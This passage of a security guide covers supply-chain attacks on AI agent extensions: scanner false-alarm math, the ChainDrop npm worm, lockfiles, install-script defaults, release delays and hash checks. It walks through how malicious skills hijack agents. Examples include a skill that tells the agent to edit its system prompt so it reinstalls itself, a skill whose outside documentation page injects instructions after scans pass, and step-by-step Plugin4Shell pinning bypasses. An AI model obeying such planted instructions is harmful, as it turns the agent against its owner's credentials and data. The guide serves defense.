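ClawHub gave the first TradingView skill a Pass and the second no verdict. VirusTotal's result for omnicogg was clean. OpenClaw has since deleted all five and banned the accounts that published them.

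A person who read the files would have had a good chance of catching each of these skills, though they might have accepted money-radar, whose product list looked like a normal part of a comparison service. Unit 42 recommends a line-by-line audit, which works best for small packages.

### How often an alarm is right

SkillScan's precision was 86.7% on a test set in which 31.5% of skills were vulnerable, meaning that about 87 of every 100 alarms were right. Precision would be lower where vulnerable skills are less common. Malicious skills are much rarer, so most alarms about them would be false.

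The false-alarm rate in the test was 8 out of 137, or 5.8%. The largest study of deliberate harm confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose that SkillScan detected malicious skills as reliably as it detected weaknesses. It would flag 82.5% of the 157, or about 130. It would also flag 5.8% of the other 98,223, or about 5,700. The share of correct alarms would then be

130 ÷ (130 + 5,700) ≈ 2.2%,

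or about one in 45.

This calculation is only an illustration, because Liu and colleagues tested SkillScan on weaknesses, many of them innocent mistakes, and did not test it on malicious skills alone. The result also depends heavily on how many skills are malicious, so the table repeats the calculation for two of the ClawHub figures from the previous section.

| Collection | Malicious skills | Alarms that would be right | Malicious skills among those that pass |
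|---|---|---|---|
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 0.16% | 2% | 3 in 10,000 |
| ClawHub, June 2026 | 0.3% | 4% | 6 in 10,000 |
| ClawHub, early February 2026 | 11.9% | 66% | 245 in 10,000 |

The same alarm would have deserved much more weight during the ClawHavoc attack than in June. A better scanner would help, but false alarms are a problem for any scanner when malicious skills are rare. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, most of its alarms on the first collection would still be false.

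In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running SkillSpector's static checks on 107 skills, plugins and sets of settings at the company Workloft. They read all 276 findings of high or critical severity and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate but concerned known or deliberate choices. The other 269 were false alarms, some of them about security hooks that contained the patterns they were meant to block. The scanner did better on malicious skills that the testers had written and planted, stopping nine out of ten.

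In an earlier Workloft test, SkillSpector advised against installing 15 of the company's 53 skills, almost all of them official plugins from the vendors of its tools (Churchill, 2026, *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*). Automatic blocking would have stopped all 15. People who see warnings like these every day will probably start to ignore them. It would be better to block a flagged extension until a named person has read the flagged lines, then record the decision so that the same finding doesn't raise another alarm.

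### What a passed scan justifies

In the first row of the table, a pass reduces the chance that a skill is malicious from about 16 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. This is a useful reduction for a check that takes seconds, but it assumes that the attacker didn't prepare for the scanner. If the attacker has already tested the skill on the same scanner, a pass is almost no evidence that the skill is safe. Trail of Bits found several ways past a scanner published by Cisco.

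An extension that passes the earlier checks should still go on to manual review, but most of that review can be skipped if the extension has access to very little. For example, passing might be enough for a skill that contains only instructions, if the agent using it has no shell, no private data and no way to send messages. A native plugin still needs the manual review because it can read everything the Gateway can.

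Two scanners that work differently are better than two of the same kind, because their findings rarely overlap. The scanner is also third-party software, so it needs its own review. Alfred and Bob pinned SkillSpector to one version, read its build files before installing it, and ran it without credentials or network access.

### When writing the skill oneself is cheaper

A careful review takes perhaps half an hour, and each update needs another review. For a simple task, the owner can often write the instructions in about that time and never has to check a stranger's updates. In the collection that Liu and colleagues analyzed, 88.5% of the skills were instructions without scripts, so an ordinary user could probably replace many published skills, especially those that describe how a person or company likes things done, which the owner would have to rewrite anyway.

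Writing a replacement for an extension makes less sense when the extension contains difficult code, such as code that handles encryption or a messaging service's protocol. The replacement would probably have more vulnerabilities than the original, and nobody else would be looking for them. In such cases, it is better to review an established extension and keep a copy of the version that passed.

Many owners will have the agent write the skill for them. They should describe the task in their own words rather than give the agent a stranger's skill to rewrite, because the model might follow any hidden instructions in it or copy them into the new version. They should read the result before enabling it, including the names of any packages the agent added.

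## Reviewing and locking package dependencies

An extension that passes review can still bring in dozens of packages that the reviewer never opened. When a native OpenClaw plugin loads a package, that package's code runs inside the Gateway with all the plugin's permissions, so a date library several levels down the dependency tree can read the same tokens as the plugin. The core's own dependencies have the same access.

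### How the risk adds up

Suppose that an agent and its extensions need 300 packages, and that each has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year. Both numbers are assumptions. If the packages are independent, the chance that all 300 stay clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 74%. In general, for n packages that each have a yearly chance p, the chance of at least one malicious release is

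1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%.

The result is 63% with 1,000 packages and 14% with 150, so it is worth removing packages the agent doesn't need.

Compromises are not independent, because one person often maintains many packages and an attacker who takes over that person's account gets all of them. Suppose the 300 packages belong to 30 maintainers with ten each, and a compromise always affects all ten. The chance of having any malicious packages in a given year falls to about 3%, but a year with any now has ten at once. The expected number stays at 0.3 a year. The simple formula therefore overestimates how often such years occur and underestimates how many packages are compromised in them.

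The 26% figure is also not the chance of an infection, because a malicious release harms only people who install it, usually in the hours before the registry removes it. Most controls in this section reduce the chance of installing such a release, but few make one less likely to appear.

### ChainDrop and the worm cycle

On August 4, 2026, an attacker used the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv, a data-storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), written for StepSecurity, gives a detailed timeline of the attack. At 09:02 UTC the attacker pushed a commit that added two files and a preinstall script, a command that npm runs before it finishes installing a package. The commit also included a test that checked for the script, to make it look like a planned feature. At 09:35 the project's own release workflow published the result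 as keyv 6.0.0. npm went back to the previous version at about 11:15, but by 13:20 the worm had reached packages from more than a dozen other organizations.

Microsoft's *ChainDrop supply chain compromise* and Likhith describe the same cycle:

1. Someone installs an infected package on a laptop or a build machine, and the preinstall script starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the machine for npm and GitHub tokens, cloud keys and the credentials of AI agents. Its list of targets includes OpenClaw's configuration file, openclaw.json.
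3. With a stolen npm token, it looks up every package that the token's owner may publish.
4. It downloads the latest version of each, adds itself and the preinstall script, raises the last part of the version number (from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2, say), and publishes the package.
5. Someone else installs one of those packages.

The packages kept working, and many of the malicious versions had no matching change in the public source code.

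The worm could also spread without npm, by using stolen GitHub tokens to add settings files to the victim's repositories. One file made VS Code start the worm when a developer opened the folder. Another was a hook meant to start the worm with each Claude Code session, but Unit 42 found that the hook failed in the sample it analyzed because the worm's main program was in a different folder. None of the package controls described here would stop the worm from spreading this way.

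The cycle depends on tokens that can publish without two-factor authentication, or on a build workflow with publishing rights. Four days before ChainDrop, GitHub announced in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) that these tokens could no longer add maintainers or create more tokens, though they could still publish. GitHub plans to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027, after which they will only be able to queue a release for a maintainer's approval.

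About 450 packages is a safe estimate of ChainDrop's size, although reports range from about 400 to 1,300. The highest figure comes from TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, which counts versions as packages. The article itself cites the security company Aikido's count of 868 packages and 1,381 versions. *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives 434 packages for the same 1,381 versions, and since 868 is exactly twice 434, somebody probably counted each package twice. The other package counts are close to 434: Likhith gives 444, the security company Integrity360 gives 452, and Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gives more than 430.

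The number of versions the worm published is less certain. Likhith counted 2,212 and Integrity360 2,251, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, reports over 1,300. The worm published many versions of some packages, so a list made early in the day or from incomplete data could easily miss hundreds. Anyone checking a machine against such a list should use the longest one available.

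### Lockfiles, exact versions and hashes

A JavaScript project lists its direct dependencies in a file called package.json, usually as version ranges. The entry "^2.4.1" accepts any later version below 3.0.0, so if a worm publishes 2.4.2, the next fresh installation will probably include it. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package the project installs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. The command `npm ci` installs those versions and stops if the lockfile and package.json disagree.

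A lockfile protects a project from malicious releases that appear after the lockfile was created, but only when the installation uses it. Likhith searched about 44,000 public build runs for connections to ChainDrop's server and found ten from a real project, Backstage, a portal for software developers. Backstage had a lockfile, and the attack never changed it. But some of Backstage's tests create a new application and install the latest versions of its dependencies, and those tests ran the worm. StepSecurity found no evidence of stolen credentials, because the test workflows used none of the project's secrets.

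Writing "2.4.1" instead of "^2.4.1" in package.json pins the version of one direct dependency, but not the versions of that package's own dependencies. Exact versions are mainly useful in packages meant for others to install, since npm ignores a dependency's own package-lock.json.

The lockfile also stores a hash for each package, a short value computed from the file's contents. After a download, npm computes the hash again and rejects the file if the two differ. This catches files that someone altered in a cache or a company's mirror of the registry, but not packages that were malicious from the start. ChainDrop computed correct hashes for the packages it altered, so anyone who added one of them to a lockfile recorded a valid hash of the infected version.

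### Reviewing changes to the lockfile

Every update changes the lockfile, and that change is a convenient place to catch trouble before it reaches the main branch. Few people read these changes, since a small update can alter hundreds of lines. A reviewer can still check a few things quickly:

- Is there a package that was not in the tree before? Look up its age, its publisher and the reason for it.
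- Does any package come from a Git repository or an unfamiliar web address instead of the registry?
- Has a package gained an install script?

With Mastra, the answer to the opening question would have been easy-day-js, a day-old copy of a well-known library. The keyv release would have been harder to catch, because its lockfile entry would have looked like any other upgrade. The reviewer would have had to compare the package with the previous release, which `npm diff` does. Likhith compared it with the last release candidate and found two new files and a changed package.json, but no changes to the compiled files. A 727 KB file of unreadable code that runs during installation has no obvious purpose in a library for storing data.

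This kind of comparison works best for detecting attacks that add something. It is much less likely to reveal a small, deliberate flaw in a file where hundreds of lines have changed for legitimate reasons.

### Turning off install scripts

According to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. Until July 2026, npm ran the install scripts of every dependency without asking. npm 12, released on July 8, changed three defaults, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes:

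- Dependencies' install scripts do not run unless the project allows them. This includes node-gyp, a tool that compiles native code and that npm used to start whenever a package contained a file called binding.gyp. Attackers had already begun using that file to avoid scanners that looked only for scripts.
- npm refuses dependencies from Git repositories. A Git dependency could include a settings file that replaced the git program with the attacker's own, which ran code even for users who had turned scripts off.
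- npm refuses dependencies from other web addresses.

A user can list the waiting scripts with `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending`, approve the necessary ones, and keep the resulting list in package.json. The command shows what each script runs but not what that program does, so the user still has to read the program's code. Some approvals are hard to avoid because packages such as the database library better-sqlite3 have to compile native code. If nobody approves the better-sqlite3 script, npm prints a warning but completes the installation, and the program fails later when it tries to load the missing compiled code. A stricter setting, `strict-allow-scripts`, makes the installation fail instead, which suits build machines better because people rarely read their warnings.

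The new default would have stopped both the Mastra malware and ChainDrop's usual route. Unit 42 also found dormant code in ChainDrop for infecting the OpenSearch client library by adding a dependency on a Git commit instead of an install script. npm 12 might also have stopped this route, because it refuses such dependencies unless the user allows them.

Blocking install scripts does not stop malware that waits until a program loads the package. On July 14, six days after npm 12 came out, Microsoft (2026) identified such an attack on the packages of AsyncAPI, a standard for describing message-based services. The malware in the MemOS plugin also ran during use. Attackers will probably use this method more often now, although it misses machines where someone installs a package but never runs it.

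pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, made most of these changes earlier. Robert, a blogger who checked the release dates in the npm registry, found that it turned off dependencies' scripts in January 2025, eighteen months before npm.

| Default | npm 12 | pnpm 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Install scripts of dependencies | Off; the installation continues with a warning | Off; an unapproved script makes the installation fail |
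| Dependencies from Git or other web addresses | Refused everywhere | Refused for transitive dependencies |
| Release-age delay | Available, but off | 24 hours, with an exception |

According to pnpm's notes for version 11.1.3, the exception in the last row applies when the built-in 24-hour rule is in force and pnpm still chooses a newer version. It then adds that version to a list of exemptions and continues. Owners who want a firm rule should turn on minimumReleaseAgeStrict.

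### Waiting before installing a new release

A release-age delay makes the package manager ignore versions published too recently. The idea is that security companies find most malware quickly, so users who wait will avoid installing it. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study by William Woodruff in which eight of ten supply-chain attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known incidents and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of them.

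Incidents with known dates can be used to compare 24 hours with seven days. Makari's *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* reports that Aikido detected the Mastra attack on the day it happened.

| Incident | How long the malicious release was available | Would 24 hours have been enough? | Would seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About two hours | Yes | Yes |
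| axios, March 2026 | A few hours | Yes | Yes |
| Mastra, June 17, 2026 | Researchers found it the same day | Probably | Almost certainly |
| keyv 6.0.0, August 4, 2026 | About 1 hour 40 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| The slowest ChainDrop removals | More than seven and a half hours | Probably | Almost certainly |
| MemOS plugin, September 23, 2026 | Five days at most; researchers found it the same day | Probably | Yes |
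| The omnicogg skill on ClawHub | At least two months | No | No |

A one-day delay would have been enough, or probably enough, for every package in the table. The extra six days allow for slower cases, such as malware that appears just before a holiday. However, the table is biased in favor of delays because it can't include attacks that nobody has found yet. The omnicogg skill stayed on ClawHub long after its disclosure, so a delay helps only if the registry acts on what researchers find.

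Seven days is a reasonable default wait before installing ordinary updates to an agent that holds credentials. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits three days, and Snyk's waits 21. The wait causes moderate inconvenience. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, counted 71 refused downloads in the first twelve days of a company-wide rule, and the ones he checked were all normal releases.

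The more serious drawback of a delay is that it also holds back security fixes. Dependabot therefore exempts updates that fix a published vulnerability. When setting exemptions by hand, it is safer to exempt one version than a whole package, because a permanent exemption removes the protection from every later release. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is building its delay this way, with the user asking for a specific new version and the lockfile recording the choice. It is also worth checking that a published advisory names the version as the fix before exempting it, because an attacker can call any release urgent.

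A delay can be useless without anyone noticing if its units or dates are wrong. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, mcollina points out that npm's min-release-age counts days, while pnpm's minimumReleaseAge counts minutes, so a 7 copied from npm to pnpm gives a delay of seven minutes. npm and PyPI record when they received each version, but for code from Git, some tools use the commit date, which whoever makes the commit can set to anything. Nesbitt describes how Dependabot would accept a release from yesterday if its commit was 100 days old.

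### Who finds the malware during the delay

A common objection is that delaying installation works only if somebody else installs the package first. If everyone waited a week, nobody would discover a problem until the week was over, and waiting would have no benefit.

Automated monitors found the malicious packages in ChainDrop, whereas the objection depends on victims making most of the discoveries. StepSecurity's monitor flagged the releases within minutes. Elastic Security Labs learned of the attack from its own monitor at about 5:39 a.m. US Eastern time. Elastic labels the time EST, but if it means the daylight time in force in August, the alert came four minutes after the release of keyv 6.0.0. Such monitors fetch new releases as they appear, and analysts can then run suspicious ones on isolated machines. This work would continue even if every ordinary user waited to install new releases.

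Monitors can still miss malware that does nothing for ten days or acts only on a particular company's machines, since it may look harmless in a laboratory. ChainDrop's dormant code for OpenSearch would have run in only one workflow of one repository, and Unit 42 found it by examining the worm's code. If delays become common, attackers have more reason to write malware that waits. But waiting makes their work slower and riskier, because researchers can read the code in the meantime.

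### Checking for known malware and vulnerabilities

Tools such as `npm audit` check the package versions in a lockfile against a database of security advisories, which cover both malicious releases and ordinary vulnerabilities. GitHub's database gained more than 6,500 malware advisories for npm in the year to May 2026.

The check can find only what somebody has already reported, so a project that installed keyv 6.0.0 at 09:36 on August 4 would have passed. Combining the check with a delay gives researchers time to write the advisory. Repeating the check every day on packages already in use is also useful, because an advisory that appears on Thursday may concern something installed on Tuesday. By then it is too late to prevent the infection, but the owner at least learns which machines to clean.

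In October 2026, GitHub began offering a firewall for npm that applies several of these controls before a download. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026), it can block packages based on malware advisories, vulnerabilities, attestations, install scripts and age. A central rule also covers people who forget to configure their machines.

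### Provenance attestations

Provenance attestations, the signed records of a package's source and build, are most useful for spotting releases that lack them. In the axios attack, someone used a stolen token to publish the malicious versions by hand, and the missing attestation was the clearest sign that something was wrong. There was a similar sign in the Mastra releases. Setting pnpm's optional `trustPolicy` to `no-downgrade` makes it refuse a version with weaker evidence of origin than earlier versions had.

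keyv 6.0.0 would have passed any such test, because its attestation was valid, like those of the Red Hat packages, and correctly identified the attacker's commit. As Likhith puts it, provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized." The dormant OpenSearch code would likewise have produced a valid attestation from inside the project's own workflow. A user should therefore treat a missing attestation as a reason to stop, if the project normally provides one, but should not skip other checks because an attestation is present.

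### How OpenClaw handles its dependencies

OpenClaw's developers use pnpm and keep its lockfile, pnpm-lock.yaml, in the repository. OpenClaw's *Dependency locking* calls this file the boundary for reviewing dependencies. When a pull request changes a dependency, even a transitive one, reviewers can see the change in the lockfile. Builds from source use the same file.

However, most owners install the package from npm rather than building from source, and that package does not include the lockfile. Packages could previously include a lockfile called npm-shrinkwrap.json, which npm followed on the user's machine. npm removed this feature in version 12 and suggests bundling the dependencies' files in the package instead.

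OpenClaw reviews and locks the dependencies of most of its official plugins. Before publishing one, its tools determine which versions npm would install and reject any that are missing from the reviewed lockfile. They then pack the dependencies into the plugin. An owner who installed such a plugin on the morning of August 4 would have received the files that OpenClaw packed earlier, regardless of what was on npm. However, a vulnerability in a bundled package stays there until OpenClaw publishes the plugin again.

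Two groups of packages do not have this protection. OpenClaw's *Plugin dependency resolution* lists seven plugins, including those for Codex, Microsoft Teams and llama.cpp, that depend on large native files for each type of computer. The plugins specify exact versions of their direct dependencies, but npm chooses the transitive ones during installation. The main openclaw package also gets its dependencies during installation. Two people who install the same version of OpenClaw a week apart can end up with different code, some of which may never have been in the reviewed lockfile. Owners can reduce this risk by setting npm's min-release-age to 7 before they install OpenClaw. If they need a new OpenClaw release sooner, they can exempt that package and keep the delay for its dependencies.

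OpenClaw installs plugins with scripts turned off, whichever version of npm the owner has. This protects only the installation, not the Gateway that later loads the plugin. OpenClaw gives each npm plugin its own folder so that its dependencies don't mix with those of other plugins. It also turns off npm's advisory check during these installations, so an owner who wants that check has to run it separately. Third-party plugin authors decide whether to bundle or lock their dependencies.

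### What blocks an OpenClaw release

Before a release, OpenClaw checks the packages in its lockfiles against npm's advisories and those the packages' developers have published on GitHub. A malware advisory for any package stops the release, but even critical vulnerabilities produce only a warning. If the scan reaches a limit, such as five minutes or 4,000 requests, it reports partial coverage.

The developers reason that a malware advisory marks a compromised package, while a vulnerability can wait for an ordinary update after the release. There are good arguments for this. The version that owners already have often contains the same vulnerable package, in which case blocking the new version protects nobody and may delay urgent fixes to OpenClaw itself, a real concern for a project with 470 advisories in eleven weeks. Many vulnerabilities are also in functions that OpenClaw never calls. A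 strict gate would also push the developers to install newly released versions of dependencies in a hurry, which a release-age delay is meant to prevent.

On the other hand, people get used to warnings that never stop anything. OpenClaw runs a stricter audit every day that fails visibly when it finds a vulnerability, but pull requests don't have to wait for it, and the documented policy sets no deadline for a fix. If a package that reads incoming WhatsApp messages had a critical flaw, even an accidental one, a stranger might be able to attack every Gateway connected to WhatsApp, and the next release could still go out with only a warning.

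Most vulnerabilities should not block a release. The exceptions are flaws that attackers are already using or that a stranger can reach by sending a message. For those, a named maintainer should have to approve the release and write down why releasing is safer than waiting.

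## Making sure that what runs is what was reviewed

Reviews, scans and advisory checks all apply to files as they were on a particular day. The agent loads an extension later, often many times over several months, and the extension may have changed by then. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

An unreviewed change can arrive in three ways. The author may release a new version, the agent may install something other than the approved version, or somebody may edit a web page that the extension tells the agent to follow.

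### postmark-mcp

In September 2025, Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. An unrelated developer had copied the code from Postmark's genuine server of the same name on GitHub and uploaded it to npm. According to Koi, fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Recipients cannot see blind copies, and the agent still got the normal confirmation that the email was sent.

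The published dates don't support Koi's description of a tool that users had trusted for months. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to September 17. If both are right, all the harmless versions before it appeared within about two days. The download figures also suggest that the package was new, since Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and The Hacker News reported only 1,643 in total.

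Koi's rough estimate is that about 300 organizations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day. This assumes that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use. The real numbers could be much lower, because mirrors and security scanners also download packages.

A reviewer should check the dates of the fifteen earlier versions in npm's public records before treating them as a good track record. An owner who had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have received the added line.

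### Cloned skills that changed later

Attackers used the same method on a larger scale on skills.sh. Zenity (2026), which sells security software for agents, announced in August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, some of them copies of real skills under similar names. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers made the copies first and added credential-stealing code later. Anyone who reviewed a copy before the code was added would have found a harmless duplicate of a useful skill.

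The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that one family of copies had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this figure is total downloads, not separate victims. It may include people who installed a copy while it was harmless and never updated it, and Vercel has caught others inflating their install counts on skills.sh. According to Zenity's announcement, a single skill had over 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. That skill reached the top 150 of a popular registry.

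A malicious skill can also change parts of the agent that the owner approved separately. One skill that Zenity found told the agent to edit its system prompt, the permanent instructions at the start of its context, so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another uninstalled Claude's own skill-creator and took its place. An owner therefore needs to check every installed extension for changes, even those with no new version.

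Zenity also found hundreds of package names that an attacker had reserved but left empty. A scanner can't detect anything malicious in an empty package, and the attacker can add code to it at any time.

An honest author can also lose control of a skill. AIR, the company that later described TrojanPony, published *Plugin4Shell* in September 2026. By AIR's own count, attackers hijacked 925 skills already in use through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents.

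### Plugin4Shell

A common defense against such changes is to pin a plugin to one Git commit. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from its contents and history, so changing the files changes the hash. A marketplace (a catalog of plugins for an agent) can list the reviewed commit's hash next to the plugin's address. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line tool describes a pinned installation as unaffected by later changes to the repository's branches.

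AIR found that this was not true of four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. They requested the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. An attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account or by being the author. For three of the agents, the attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker creates a branch that contains malicious code and names it after the pinned hash.
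2. The attacker makes this the repository's default branch, so that anyone who copies the repository gets it.
3. The agent copies the repository and asks Git to check out the hash. Git finds both a branch and a commit that match, and chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and records it as the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw. It fetched the correct commit but then referred to it by the name FETCH_HEAD, which Git gives to whatever it fetched last. If the repository's default branch was also called FETCH_HEAD, Git used that branch instead.

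*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without the victim doing anything at the time of the attack.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that checks which commit is actually in place and stops if it is the wrong one. In simplified form, with PIN standing for the approved hash, the code before the fix is:

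```
git checkout "$PIN"
```

and after the fix:

```
git checkout "$PIN"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN" || exit 1
```

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told all four vendors in June and published its findings on September 17. On September 27, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on June 16 | The release has nine notes, none of which mentions the fix |
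| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix on August 12 | The changelog lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix as of September 27 | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it because it is retiring the program | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

The day after AIR published, the flaw still had no identifier in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities, and none of the vendors had issued an advisory, so a scanner for known vulnerabilities would probably have missed it. Owners should check their agent's version number instead of searching the release notes for a warning.

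AIR says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, which does not mean anyone attacked them. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot required a hosting service that accepts branch names that look like hashes. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects such names, so plugins hosted there were not exposed to that version. The Gemini CLI version worked even on GitHub. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says was unaffected.

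AIR is right that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem. The marketplace had recorded the correct hash, and the error occurred on the user's machine. Only an update to the agent could correct it.

### The brand-landingpage experiment

An extension's files can match their hashes and still lead the agent to unreviewed instructions. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to interview users about their brand and then build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR says it spent less than an hour preparing the experiment.

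Hoppe found no malicious line in the skill's text. Before the interview, the agent was to read Stitch's documentation, install the software if it was missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. The skill also told the agent to "consider the Stitch SDK documentation as the ground truth", which an honest author might write for software that changes often. However, the documentation link led to a domain that AIR controlled and had named to look like Google's.

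AIR got the skill into wshobson/agents, a public collection on GitHub, and promoted it with an Instagram ad. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR changed the outside page after every scanner it tried had marked the skill as safe. The scanners could not have found the later instructions in the skill's files, because AIR never put them there.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the experiment collected each user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says the experiment reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Hoppe found the pull request, its review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still available on September 23. This supports AIR's account of how the skill spread, but the figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR. AIR later claimed that it "seized control" of these agents, which an attacker could have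 done with that access but AIR did not.

A careful reviewer would list every outside address and could look up Google's official one in a minute, so Hoppe seems too pessimistic in arguing that anyone who didn't know the real address had no chance of noticing the trick. But checking the address would not help if an attacker later broke into the genuine documentation site.

*Technical Report*, which counted malicious skills in an old snapshot of ClawHub, has a risk category for outside addresses that could control an agent's behavior while it runs. It rates this risk as medium, which is understandable because many legitimate skills link to documentation. But an owner who blocks only high-risk findings would let through a skill like brand-landingpage.

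An agent may well follow hostile instructions once it reads them. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a test of 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code, another coding agent.

The operator of a remote MCP server can also change what the server returns without a commit, a review or an automated test (Red Hat, 2026). If a plugin contains only the server's address, pinning the plugin prevents changes to the address but not to the tools behind it.

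### Which defenses work against which change

The table assumes that the reviewer approved a harmless version and that the owner keeps using it.

| Change | Pinning the version | Checking file hashes | Keeping a local copy of outside pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version is malicious, as with postmark-mcp | Works | Works | Doesn't help |
| The agent installs the wrong commit, as in Plugin4Shell | Fails | Works | Doesn't help |
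| Another extension alters an approved one | Fails | Works | Doesn't help |
| Somebody changes an outside page, as with brand-landingpage | Fails | Fails | Works if the agent uses only the copy |
| The operator of a remote tool server changes its tools | Fails | Fails | Can reveal changed descriptions, but not changed code |

### Checking the files' hashes

A hash check compares the installed files with the files the reviewer read, regardless of which program installed them or what version number they have. The reviewer must compute the approved hashes from the reviewed copy, because hashes computed from the installed copy would match whatever the agent had installed, even if it was the wrong commit.

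On Linux, this command lists every file in the current folder with its SHA-256 hash:

```
find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2
```

For the pdf-processing skill from the opening section, the approved list might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
91c4e0...  ./SKILL.md
5e07ab...  ./extract.py
```

After an unreviewed update, the same command might print:

```
d83a17...  ./SKILL.md
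5e07ab...  ./extract.py
2b9fc4...  ./update.py
```

SKILL.md has changed, extract.py has not, and update.py is new. A short script can compare the two lists before the agent starts and refuse to start it if they differ. The script should compare the complete lists rather than use `sha256sum --check`, which tests only the files named in the approved list and would miss update.py. The command above skips symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, so a reviewer should reject extensions that contain them or check the links separately.

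A different hash proves that a file has changed, but not that the change is harmful. Some extensions cause false alarms by saving temporary data in their own folders. Moving that data elsewhere is safer than excluding a subfolder from the check, because an attacker could put code in the excluded subfolder.

The list also needs protection, because a native plugin could rewrite any list that the Gateway's account can modify. The owner should keep the list and the script under a different account. The extension folders should be read-only for the agent's account, so that neither the agent nor its extensions can change a file after the check.

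OpenClaw loads a changed SKILL.md at the agent's next turn, so a check that runs only at startup would miss later edits. Owners who use Skill Workshop, which lets the agent write its own skills, have to either exclude those skills from the check or approve each change themselves. Approving each change is safer, since a prompt injection could otherwise become a permanent instruction.

### Turning off automatic updates

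An automatic update installs code before anyone on the user's side has read it, so owners should turn off automatic updates for extensions that can reach credentials or private data. Trent recommends turning them off wherever an agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. Turning off updates also holds back security fixes, as a release-age delay does, so checking for new versions monthly is a reasonable compromise if the owner also follows the extension's security advisories.

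The agent itself needs a different policy, because a flaw in it can make every pin ineffective. Claude Code users who installed each new version after a seven-day delay would have had the Plugin4Shell fix by June 23, nearly three months before AIR published the details. Users who updated only when the release notes mentioned a security problem could have remained exposed.

OpenClaw's owners can't completely separate these two policies, because a core update can also update official plugins. After each core update, they should compute new hashes for those plugins and read the changes in any that handle messages or credentials.

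The same policy applies to build automation. Red Hat notes that a workflow that refers to a GitHub Action (a reusable build step) by the branch name "main" runs whatever code is on that branch at the time. Maintainers should refer to a reviewed commit instead.

### Reviewing the difference between versions

Reading only what has changed is much faster than repeating a full review. The owner downloads the new version to a folder that the agent doesn't use and compares it with the approved copy:

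```
diff -r approved/ candidate/
```

With postmark-mcp, comparing the new version with the old one would have shown the added line that contained a stranger's email address. A reviewer could have asked why it was there without knowing much about email software. The reviewer should look for new addresses, new files, wider permissions and changes to any command that the extension runs. If the new version has compiled or otherwise unreadable code, the reviewer can't tell from the comparison what changed and should treat it as a new extension.

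An attacker can also spread a change over several updates. One version might add an error-reporting function, the next might add more detail to its reports, and a third might change where they are sent. Each change could look reasonable to someone who compares only the latest two versions, so it is worth rereading the whole extension occasionally, especially after a change of maintainer.

### Keeping copies of outside instructions

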